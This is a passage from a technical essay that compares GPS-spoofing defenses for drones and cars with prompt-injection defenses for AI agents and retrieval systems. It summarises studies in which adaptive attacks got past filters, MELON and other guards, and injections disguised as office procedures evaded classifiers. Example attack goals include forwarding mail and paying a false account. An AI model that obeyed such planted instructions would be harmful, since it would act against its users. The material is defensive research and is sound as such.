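exceeds 3.841 only 5% of the time. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe this chi-squared test as one of the most widely used for Kalman filters and 3.841 as the usual threshold. The filter either discards a measurement that scores higher or gives it less weight.

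Suppose the prediction and the sensor each have a variance of 0.5 m². The variances add to 1, so the score is the square of the discrepancy in meters. A reading 3 meters from the prediction scores 9, and the filter rejects it. A reading 1.5 meters away scores 2.25 and passes. *K* is one half, so the estimate moves by 0.75 meters. The largest discrepancy that passes is about 1.96 meters, so a single forged reading can move the estimate by at most 0.98 meters. But the filter tests each reading separately, so it doesn't limit the total error from a series of forged readings.

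Autopilots often rescale the score so that the threshold is 1. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, good sensors typically score below 0.3 in flight. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) explains that PX4, another widely used autopilot, ignores readings that score above 1 and treats a long series of them as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. A single rejection means little, because genuine readings are sometimes rejected too. If the threshold rejects 5% of genuine readings, a receiver that reports five times a second loses one about every four seconds, but the next reading arrives 0.2 seconds later.

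### Tests that use more than one reading

A cumulative-sum test adds up the scores over time, so it can detect errors that are too small to fail the test individually. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the rule

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − *b*)

where *z*ₖ is now the score of reading *k* and *b* is a fixed amount that the test subtracts each time. The alarm goes off when *S* passes a threshold, and the sum starts again from zero.

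For one coordinate, genuine readings score 1 on average, so if *b* is 1.5, the sum keeps falling back to zero. If every reading scored 2.25, low enough for the test of single readings to accept, the sum would rise by 0.75 each time and pass a threshold of 6 at the ninth reading.

Setting *b* too low makes the sum grow even without an attack. Murguia and Ruths worked out how to choose *b* and the threshold to get a desired false alarm rate. They also calculated the most damage an attacker could do without triggering an alarm, and compared the two kinds of test on a simulated chemical reactor. Their results assume a linear system with known random noise, which only approximates a real drone. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) applies a two-sided version, which tracks errors in each direction, to self-driving vehicles.

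Other tests check the residuals for patterns. Without an attack, residuals scatter randomly around zero, so ten in a row should fall on the same side only about once in 500 sequences of ten. An attacker may keep every error within the limits of the ordinary test, so *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) and *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) both add checks for non-random behavior.

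A vehicle's physical limits allow another check. If a drone can accelerate by at most 10 m/s², then after one second it can be no more than 5 meters from where constant velocity would have taken it. If a reading implies a larger deviation than this plus the normal sensor error, something is wrong. But the software's model of the drone is usually simplified. The estimator in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026), for example, tracks only position and velocity, while the real drone also tilts and rotates. Engineers have to allow for the resulting errors, so small forgeries can go undetected.

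Receivers can also check the signal itself, such as its strength or its Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion). Sharifi and colleagues rate these checks as simple to implement but ineffective against stealthy spoofing.

Noise limits all of these tests. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* that if sensors were perfect, any disagreement would expose an attack. With real sensors, a small disagreement may be ordinary error. Adding sensors doesn't always solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found periods in which forged GPS could dominate a self-driving system's combined estimate.

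### Why no equation of motion exists for a document

A language model can calculate how probable a text is, which provides a kind of prediction for an inbox, where no equation of motion applies. But harmless documents differ so much from one another that this prediction would have a very large variance. If the drone's prediction had a variance of 10,000 m² instead of 0.5 m², a reading 150 meters off would score only 2.25 and pass.

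Improbable text also isn't necessarily hostile, and an attacker can write an injection that reads like an ordinary office notice. A limit on a position residual limits the damage from one reading, because the residual measures the error that causes the damage. A text's score isn't tied to harm in this way, so an email that barely passes a filter can still contain an instruction for the agent to empty a bank account.

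Defenses for agents therefore replace the physical prediction with classifiers, which rely on examples of earlier attacks, or with causal attribution, which compares the agent's action with what it would have done if outside text had less power to direct it.

### Classifiers for incoming text

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each piece of incoming content, and other software blocks the content if the score is too high. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector all work this way.

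*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such filters on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and four fixed attack templates. Protect AI's detector stopped every attack that used the two older templates. The other two templates imitate a message from the user, and the detector let through 4% and 10% of the attacks that used them. Without a filter, about 33% of the attacks using each of these two templates succeeded.

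The filters also blocked useful content. Without any attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks with no filter, 40% with PromptGuard, 35% with PIGuard and 33% with Protect AI's detector. *PIPETTE* attributes such losses to filters that discard a whole tool output when they flag it. In its tests on a small Qwen model, PIGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 33% to 3%, but the agent's task completion rate under attack also fell from 44% to 34%. An agent that rejects an email may have no other source for its contents, whereas a drone soon receives another GPS reading.

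The PromptArmor method, which shares its name with the security company, asks a general-purpose language model to find and remove injected instructions. It lowered the average attack success rate to 0.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agent still completed 54% of its tasks without an attack. He et al. suspect that the model recognized the attack templates from its training, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well the method would stop new attacks.

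### Asking what caused a tool call

He and colleagues' own defense, AttriGuard, examines the agent's actions instead of judging the incoming text. It checks whether a tool call follows from the user's request or depends on outside content that directs the agent. They define the "control effect" of outside content on a tool call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | *H*) − log *p*(*c* | *H*⁰)

*H* is the agent's actual history, and *H*⁰ is the same history with the outside content reduced to information that can't direct the agent. If planted text raises the probability of a forwarding command from 0.1% to 90%, the control effect is about 6.8. The effect is zero if the text doesn't change the probability.

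The control effect is the closest counterpart to a residual, with the agent's behavior under *H*⁰ as the prediction. It can't be calculated exactly, because no method perfectly separates information from direction and many commercial models don't reveal the necessary probabilities. AttriGuard approximates it in three steps:

- A language model rewrites the outside content. It turns code-like structures into prose and commands into statements that the text contains a command. At the strictest setting, it also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.
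- The agent decides again, with the same record of past actions but with the rewritten content. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the two runs from drifting apart for harmless reasons.
- If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard executes it. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. AttriGuard blocks any other call and warns the agent.

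The agent still works from the original content, and AttriGuard uses the rewritten version only for comparison. When He and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1-mini agent only rewritten content, it completed 62% of its tasks instead of 71%.

None of the four fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on any of the four models tested. The check roughly tripled the time per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 11 to 32 seconds. Agents completed about as many tasks as before in most task sets, but Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls. The mildest rewriting setting let 12% of attacks through on GPT-4.1-mini.

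Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, delete content instead of rewriting it. Before an agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message, their software removes the user's request and each tool result in turn. Each time, it measures how much less probable the action becomes:

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

*Y* is the proposed action, *C* is the context and *X* is the piece removed. In normal operation, the user's request usually influences the action most. If a tool result has more influence than the request, or falls short of it by less than a set margin, the software cleans that result, erases the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it and lets the agent decide again. A smaller model estimates the probabilities to save time. Attack success rates were close to zero on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and DoomArena.

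Kim and colleagues also prove that the chance of a successful attack over *T* steps is at most

*T* × *M* × exp(−(β + γ))

*M* is the number of malicious actions available, β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without outside content, and γ measures how well cleaning works. With ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound is 0.23% if β + γ is 10, but 34% if the sum is 5. The proof assumes that cleaning works on every attack, but an attacker would try to make it fail.

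Like MELON, AttriGuard misses a false account number in a payment the user requested. Its rewriting deliberately preserves facts, so the number appears in both runs. The AttriGuard paper acknowledges that attribution can't verify content the user has told the agent to rely on. It excludes 62 of 944 attack cases, in which either the user fully delegates a decision to content an attacker can edit, such as a to-do list, or the attack only changes the agent's written answer.

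AttriGuard's prediction is also less independent of the attacker than a drone's. A GPS spoofer doesn't control the inertial sensors that help predict the drone's position, but the input to AttriGuard's second run still includes a version of the attacker's text.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Testing a defense against fixed attacks doesn't show how it performs against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs attacks to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

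Ten of the defenses target prompt injection, and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The team attacked them by repeatedly proposing texts, scoring the results and improving the best ones. Depending on the defense, the team used calculations on the model's internal values, an attacker model trained by trial and error, or a search in which a language model rewrote the texts. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

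| Approach | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Using a secret test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

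Spotlighting marks text to show the model what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Data Sentinel gives the model a secret word to repeat and raises an alarm if the incoming text distracts the model from doing so. MELON runs the model a second time with a secret substitute request. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know its design, and in 95% when the attacker did.

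Successful attacks on the filters often looked like ordinary office procedures. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many more harmless messages. The next table shows the trade-off for filters and MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search for attacks had up to 800 attempts per scenario and counted as successful if at least one worked.

| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds |
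|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Resistance also varied by model. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios with no added defense and in 49% with PIGuard.

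These rates are much higher than those in Gray Swan's competition partly because they count scenarios broken after many attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, at most 2.4% of individual submissions against MELON succeeded on any of the models tested, yet participants beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

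The attacker had advantages that are rare in practice, including feedback from the agent and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken at all, not how difficult that would be. Their results refute the claims of near-perfect protection but don't show that filters are useless. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited layer against unsophisticated attacks. They didn't test designs that lock the agent's plan before it reads outside content, because attacks couldn't succeed against those designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

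### Defenses tested against adaptive attackers since

He et al. tested AttriGuard at its strictest setting with an adapted version of Nasr et al.'s search. The attacker knew how the defense worked, saw which calls it blocked and had 200 attempts in each of 61 cases.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| PromptArmor method | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
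| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |

With 500 attempts on Gemini, the attack success rate stayed at 6.6% against AttriGuard but rose to 90% against MELON. Every successful attack on AttriGuard had the same goal of getting the agent to open a particular website. The agent could mistake this for a reasonable step in the user's task, so the attacker didn't need to give an order. Attribution therefore works less well when the attacker's goal resembles the user's.

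AttriGuard's rates are promising but uncertain. The Gemini figure comes from four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be roughly 3% to 16%. The search by He and colleagues may also have been weaker than the original by Nasr and colleagues. It broke MetaSecAlign in 25% of cases, while the original broke it in 96%. The two teams used different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough.

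*PIPETTE* trains the agent's model itself to resist injections. The model learns to check in its written reasoning whether the latest observation contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's goal. The training uses varied, automatically discovered attacks, because thousands of rewordings of one strategy may teach the model to resist only that strategy.

In 40 test cases per model, this training lowered the success rate of a search based on Nasr and colleagues' method from 17.5% to 2.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% on a third model. In the same test, the search succeeded 12.5% of the time on the Llama model when it was trained with MetaSecAlign instead, and 30% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B when it was trained with SecOPD.

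An "adaptive" attacker can be one who knows the defense or one who improves the attack through repeated attempts. *PIPETTE* distinguishes the two and tests its defense against only the second kind. A small model with four billion parameters wrote the attacks, guided by the agent's behavior but without instructions about the defense. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, so *PIPETTE*'s defense has not been tested against an equally strong attacker.

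### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a classifier detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and one document in 10,000 contains an attack, about 99% of its alarms are false. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, since the true rate depends on what the agent reads.

A million documents would then include 100 attacks, of which the classifier catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. The share of alarms that are real is

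99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Detecting every attack would hardly change this share. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one in every 10,000 harmless documents. Kim and colleagues note that most content in real use is harmless, so their software cleans content only when its test detects a likely attack.

A vehicle can reduce false alarms by waiting for more readings before it raises an alarm. If each genuine reading has an independent 5% chance of failing the test, ten in a row will fail about once in ten trillion sequences. Real errors often come in runs, for example when buildings reflect satellite signals, so false alarms are more likely than this figure suggests. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a monitor set for a 5% false alarm rate raised an alarm in one of ten flights without an attack, although ten flights are too few to estimate the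 rate reliably. An agent usually can't wait for more evidence, because rereading the same email provides none.

Checking tool calls instead of documents has a similar problem. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls, a task with 18 calls has about a 17% chance of at least one wrong block. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. But if attacks were as rare among tool calls as in the example above, the user would be asked to confirm about 100 harmless calls for every real attack, and might approve the attack out of habit.

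## Checking one source against others

A drone with three altimeters can find a false one by comparing it with the other two, without predicting anything. An agent that reads several documents can likewise compare them before it accepts a claim. In both cases, the comparison helps only if the attacker controls few enough of the sources and the sources aren't all wrong for the same reason.

### How many false sensors a vehicle can tolerate

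Using the median of three altimeters protects a drone against one false reading, but not two. Suppose the altimeters read 100, 101 and 102 meters, so the median, or middle value, is 101. If an attacker makes the third altimeter read 500, the median is still 101, whereas the average rises to about 234. If the attacker also makes the second one read 501, the median becomes 500.

Most vehicles carry different kinds of sensors instead of three copies of one, so engineers need a more general rule. A vehicle's state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as its position and velocity. The vehicle is observable if engineers can work out its state from its sensor readings over some period and the commands it received. A position sensor makes a car's position and speed observable, because two positions a second apart also give the speed. A speedometer alone isn't enough, because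 a car traveling at 50 km/h could be on any street.

Secure state estimation is the problem of recovering the state when some sensors are false. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, write the system as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *a*ₜ + ψₜ

Here *x* is the state, *u* the commands, *y* the readings of *p* sensors and ψ the measurement noise. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* describe how the vehicle moves and what its sensors measure. The vector *a* contains the values the attacker adds to the readings, and its entries are zero for genuine sensors. The attacker can add any values to the readings of up to *s* sensors and change those values at any time. The vehicle's software is given *s*, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

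If an attacker controls *s* of a system's *p* sensors and there is no noise, the readings determine the state if and only if the system remains observable no matter which 2*s* sensors are removed. This requires *p* to be greater than 2*s*, so the state can be recovered only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

The factor of two comes from a possible tie between forged and genuine sensors. Suppose the readings from all but 2*s* of a car's sensors are consistent with both Main Street and Oak Street. If *s* of the remaining sensors report Main Street and the other *s* report Oak Street, either group could be the forged one. Both explanations require *s* forged sensors, so no software can determine which is correct.

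The three altimeters pass this test for *s* = 1, because any one of them alone gives the height. A car with one position sensor and two speedometers fails it, even though two of its three sensors are genuine when the attacker controls one. The attacker can add a constant 50 meters to the position reading without contradicting the speedometers. A genuine majority is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the genuine sensors also have to measure what the attacker falsified.

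Checking the condition can take a lot of computation. If five of 20 sensors may be false, there are 184,756 sets of ten sensors to remove. Shoukry and colleagues developed a solver that narrows the related search for the false sensors and applied it to an unmanned ground vehicle. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a faster method that splits the state into parts and takes a majority vote on each, but the method works only under a stricter condition.

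According to *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), some systems with less redundancy can still recover the state unless the attacker coordinates the false readings so that enough of the estimates calculated from different sensors agree on the same wrong value.

### Sensor fusion in a self-driving car

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, weighting each by its estimated reliability. In a Kalman filter, for example, a measurement with a smaller variance gets more weight. If GPS and LiDAR each measure the position with a variance of 0.01 m², GPS gets half the weight. If the LiDAR's variance rises to 0.09 m², for example because rain scatters its pulses, GPS gets 90%. This weighting gives the most accurate result when errors are accidental, but it also gives a forged GPS signal more influence whenever the genuine LiDAR readings become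 noisier.

In 2020, Shen and colleagues tested how well sensor fusion withstands GPS spoofing, using the software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system then providing taxi rides in China. Apollo combined GPS, inertial sensors and LiDAR, which located the car by matching scans to a detailed map. Its average position error of about five centimeters was the lowest among the fusion systems in recent papers from the leading robotics conferences.

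The team replayed four minutes of sensor data from a drive in Sunnyvale, California. For each ten-second window, they searched for the sequence of false GPS positions that would push Apollo's position estimate farthest sideways. In 71% of cases, the strongest attack moved the estimate by less than 50 centimeters. A car on a local road has to drift about 90 centimeters to leave the pavement. In 14% of cases, the error exceeded two meters, which is enough to take a car off even a highway.

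Sensor fusion usually withstood the attacks because the outlier test limited the shift from the first forged GPS position to about six centimeters. Five LiDAR positions then arrived before the next GPS position and pulled the estimate back. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than eight centimeters.

The large errors grew exponentially, in what Shen and colleagues call a "take-over effect". It began when the filter's own estimate and the LiDAR positions both had high uncertainty, so the filter gave GPS more weight. The forged GPS positions then pulled the estimate away from the car's true position. Eventually the genuine LiDAR positions were so far from the estimate that the outlier test, which normally keeps out false readings, rejected them, and nothing was left to correct the error.

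Shen and colleagues then simulated an attack that waits for such moments. With well-chosen settings and two minutes, it pushed the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recorded drives. When the attacker had to find the settings beforehand, the success rate was about 84%. The experiments used recorded data and assumed that the attacker could track the car's true position in real time.

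The theory of secure state estimation helps explain the weakness. Two sources can reveal a conflict, but if either may be false, comparing them can't show which one is right. Apollo had only two sources of absolute position, GPS and LiDAR, because inertial sensors measure motion, not location. It used confidence to resolve conflicts between them, but a skilled spoofer can make a forged signal look as precise as a real one. The car also had cameras, but Shen and colleagues note that such systems used them to detect obstacles and relied entirely on the position estimate to stay on the road.

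Sensor fusion designed for accuracy is not necessarily secure, because it assumes that all errors are accidental. The 2025 review *SoK* describes a similar case for the sensors that measure a vehicle's tilt, where spoofing the one sensor that dominated the calculation was enough to falsify the combined reading.

Later work adds sources that a GPS spoofer doesn't control. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) compares the satellite position with positions from Wi-Fi and cellular networks, and uses motion sensors to smooth out errors in the network positions. Liu and Papadimitratos tested the method on smartphones under real GNSS attacks and on driving data from Shen and colleagues' study, to which they added simulated networks. It detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with, at a low false alarm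 rate. The result depends on the assumption that the attacker can jam the networks but not falsify them.

A careful spoofer can choose a false route that fits both the road map and the car's actual movements, so comparing the numbers reveals no conflict. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) therefore checks whether the maneuver implied by the GNSS track matches the camera images. If the track implies a left turn, the images should show one. An attacker would then have to deceive the camera as well as the receiver. This is harder, but the check is still vulnerable because it relies on a vision-language model to interpret the images, and the experiments with robots showed that signs can mislead such models.

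### A shift that every drone shares

A swarm of drones has many receivers, though they may not all be independent sources. Each drone can measure its distance to its neighbors by radio and check that distance against the positions they report. If an attacker spoofs one drone, its reported position no longer fits the measured distances.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* examines what happens when an attacker slowly shifts all the positions together. If *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the reported positions of two drones and the attacker adds the same offset *b* to both, then

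(*z*ᵢ + *b*) − (*z*ⱼ + *b*) = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ

If an attack shifts every drone's measured position by the same offset, the distances between the drones remain correct. A check that uses only relative positions therefore gives the same result with or without the attack, however many drones take part. In simulations, one such check raised an alarm in one of 60 attacked runs, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance from its 5% false alarm rate.

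A monitor that looked for unusual residuals on each drone detected the attack in every run, but it didn't show where the swarm really was. Finding that requires an outside reference, or anchor, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks at known locations. One genuine anchor can reveal a shared shift, and three that don't lie on a line can recover every drone's position.

In a simulation with eight drones, the attack moved the whole swarm about ten meters without setting off any of the autopilots' built-in alarms. Four drones had anchors, and software used these and the measured distances to calculate the positions of the other four with a median error of 0.39 meters.

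The anchors can also be false, and the majority rule then applies to them. With a quarter of the anchors under the attacker's control, the position error was 0.31 meters, but with half of them it was 2.27 meters. The recovery method needs at least

max(2*f* + 1, *f* + 3)

anchors to tolerate *f* false ones. The first term ensures a genuine majority, and the second leaves three genuine anchors to fix the swarm's position and orientation. Tolerating one false anchor therefore takes four anchors, and tolerating three takes seven.

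Anchors that use the same wrong map will all make the same error. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sources fail. The software can't distinguish such an error from a GNSS attack, because in both cases the satellite positions and the anchors disagree by the same amount everywhere. Adding more cameras that use the same map would not help. In the simulations, adding a different kind of reference made it possible to tell the two apart in all 40 cases.

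An exactly equal shift is an idealization. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, studied attackers whose transmitters are a few kilometers away instead of in orbit. A nearby signal spreads out in a noticeable curve, so it reaches the edge of the swarm later than a satellite's signal would. At distance *q* from the swarm's center and with a transmitter at distance *d*, the extra path is about

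*q*² / (2*d*)

or 20 centimeters for a drone 45 meters from the center and a transmitter five kilometers away. The attacker can delay the signal, but the delay is the same for every drone, so it can't remove the curve.

In simulations of 16 drones, a test for this pattern detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods of straight flight. It detected the attack in every period when the swarm was turning and its receivers measured the signals' frequencies very precisely. An earlier countermeasure detected the attack in at most 5% of periods. No one has yet tried the new test on real drones.

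### Answering from separate passages

Many AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the web or a database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, and the model uses them to answer the question. Because all the passages share one context, a single malicious passage can affect how the model treats the others.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage or small group of passages, without the others in its input, and answers "I don't know" if the text doesn't help. Software then combines the answers.

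For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages, and the other nine produce six votes for Everest, one for K2 and two abstentions. Everest leads by five votes, and the malicious passage can only reduce the lead to four. In general, if the leading answer is ahead by more than *k*′ votes among the genuine passages, an attacker who controls *k*′ other passages cannot change the result.

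This guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the question, the model and the defense. It is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, which a better attack may later raise.

A simple vote doesn't work for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer but are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords and counts how many of the separate answers contain each one. A passage that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times still adds only one to the count. The model then answers the question again using the most frequent keywords instead of the passages.

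To certify a result, other software tries every set of keywords that the attacker could get past the threshold. The result counts as guaranteed only if the model answers correctly from every set. A second version of RobustRAG adds up the models' probabilities for each possible next word. A probability can't exceed one, so this also limits the influence of any single passage.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three question sets, with ten passages per question, one of them malicious. RobustRAG guaranteed the correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. On one set of short-answer questions with no attack, a Mistral model answered 71% correctly with RobustRAG and 69% without it. The models were small or are now old, but the vote-counting argument doesn't depend on the model.

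In tests with actual attacks on short-answer questions, planted instructions produced the attacker's answer 66% to 97% of the time without the defense and at most 15% of the time with it. Isolating each passage works here against both instructions and false facts, because neither can affect the answers drawn from other passages.

The guarantee no longer holds when half of the passages are malicious. It can fail with fewer, because passages without useful information don't count. If only two of ten passages contain the answer, two malicious ones are enough for a tie.

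RobustRAG also has a requirement like observability. Each passage or group of passages must be enough to answer the question, just as the remaining sensors must be enough to determine the state. A question about where a film's director was born may not meet this requirement, because one passage may name the director and another give the birthplace. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

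Larger groups give the model more information for each answer but produce fewer votes. In one test, isolating passages lowered accuracy by seven percentage points, and grouping them in threes removed the loss. But ten passages then make only four groups, so two malicious passages in different groups can control half the votes.

A similar defense did less well in *SilentRetrieval* (2026). Isolating passages and taking a vote reduced the attack success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding two defenses to the search step cut the rate to 21.3%, but answers took eleven times as long.

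#### Voting on meaning before the model answers

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking the model about every passage. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the passage close to texts with similar meanings. It then forms every possible group of three from eight passages and picks the most central group, the one that needs the smallest ball around it to contain more than half of all the groups. The model receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings in place of the original passages.

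The method requires most groups to be free of malicious passages. With *K* passages, groups of *n* and ε malicious passages, the condition is

C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*)

where C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* passages from *K*. Eight passages make 56 groups of three. One malicious passage leaves 35 clean groups, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The defense therefore tolerates a smaller share of malicious sources than an ordinary majority vote does.

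The table compares the two defenses in Tan and colleagues' own tests, in which an attacker had planted false passages. HotpotQA is a set of questions designed to require several passages to answer.

| Model and question set | RobustRAG, correct | PRA-RAG, correct | RobustRAG, attack succeeds | PRA-RAG, attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 66% | 62% | 9% | 1% |
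| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 66% | 63% | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 56% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 40% | 49% | 8% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 40% | 68% | 7% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 31% | 49% | 10% | 0% |

PRA-RAG stopped more attacks in every case, but with Mistral it gave fewer correct answers. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG.

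Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how far the attacker can shift the average meaning of the text but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Tan and colleagues measure the shift as an angle between embeddings. Under attack, the guaranteed limits ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians. Two embeddings 1.57 radians apart are at a right angle and have nothing in common by this measure, so the wider limits allow large changes in meaning. Even a small change could matter if it replaced one date or account number with another.

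The tests also reportedly used 20% malicious passages, or 1.6 out of eight, so the guarantee may not have applied to every test. The low attack success rates are better evidence for PRA-RAG than the guarantee. They cover only attacks that plant false facts, since Tan and colleagues did not design the method to stop prompt injection.

### Why voting suits facts better than actions

An agent can check which mountain is the highest against many independent sources, but its next action more often depends on a document that exists only once. If a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, the account number may be in a single email. An attacker could then send a second invoice with a different number, and searching the web won't show the agent which is correct.

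Voting among sources would stop many planted instructions. If nine emails give the agent no reason to forward the user's mail and one tells it to, the instruction is outvoted nine to one. But an installation guide that the user asked the agent to follow would also be outvoted, because no other document proposes the same steps. The agent has to determine whether the user authorized a source to direct it, and counting the sources that support an action doesn't show that.

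An agent also acts in a sequence of steps. At each step, the separate copies of the model would have to propose an action without carrying it out, because otherwise ten copies could send ten emails instead of one. The software would then have to identify which proposals amount to the same action before counting them.

Errors also add up over a task. At best, RobustRAG guarantees 71% of its answers to multiple-choice questions. If each of ten decisions independently had a 71% chance of carrying a guarantee, the chance that all ten carried one would be about 3%. A search engine can still be useful when many of its answers lack a guarantee, but a single wrong step may be enough for an agent to pay the wrong person.

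Voting can still help an agent when an action depends on a public fact. If a user asks an agent to return a product if the manufacturer has recalled it, the agent can compare several sources about the recall before acting. The strongest defenses in Wang and colleagues' benchmark barely reduced some attacks, including those that faked the fact behind such a choice. Cross-checking therefore fills part of a gap left by defenses that look for unwanted actions, as long as the fact has more than one source.

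### When ten sources are really one

Ten web pages that agree may all have copied the same press release, so the protection from a vote depends on how many independent origins the pages have. Suppose each page has a 5% chance of being false. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least six of ten are false is about three in a million. If all ten repeat one source, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single page.

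An attacker can also create several pages with little effort. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results in a trusted search engine. This is reasonable for a question about the highest mountain, but less so for one about an obscure product that only its seller and a few resellers have written about.

Software could group pages that share an owner or long stretches of text and give each group one vote, but it would miss pages that retell the same story in different words. Spoofed satellite signals from a nearby transmitter carry a geometric trace of their origin, such as the direction they arrive from. A page's wording has no such trace, so the software needs other evidence of where the page came from.

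The same problem arises when one language model checks another. Developers often use a second model to judge whether the first one's answer or planned action is right, and treat agreement as a good sign. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The tendency is stronger between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models.

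Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

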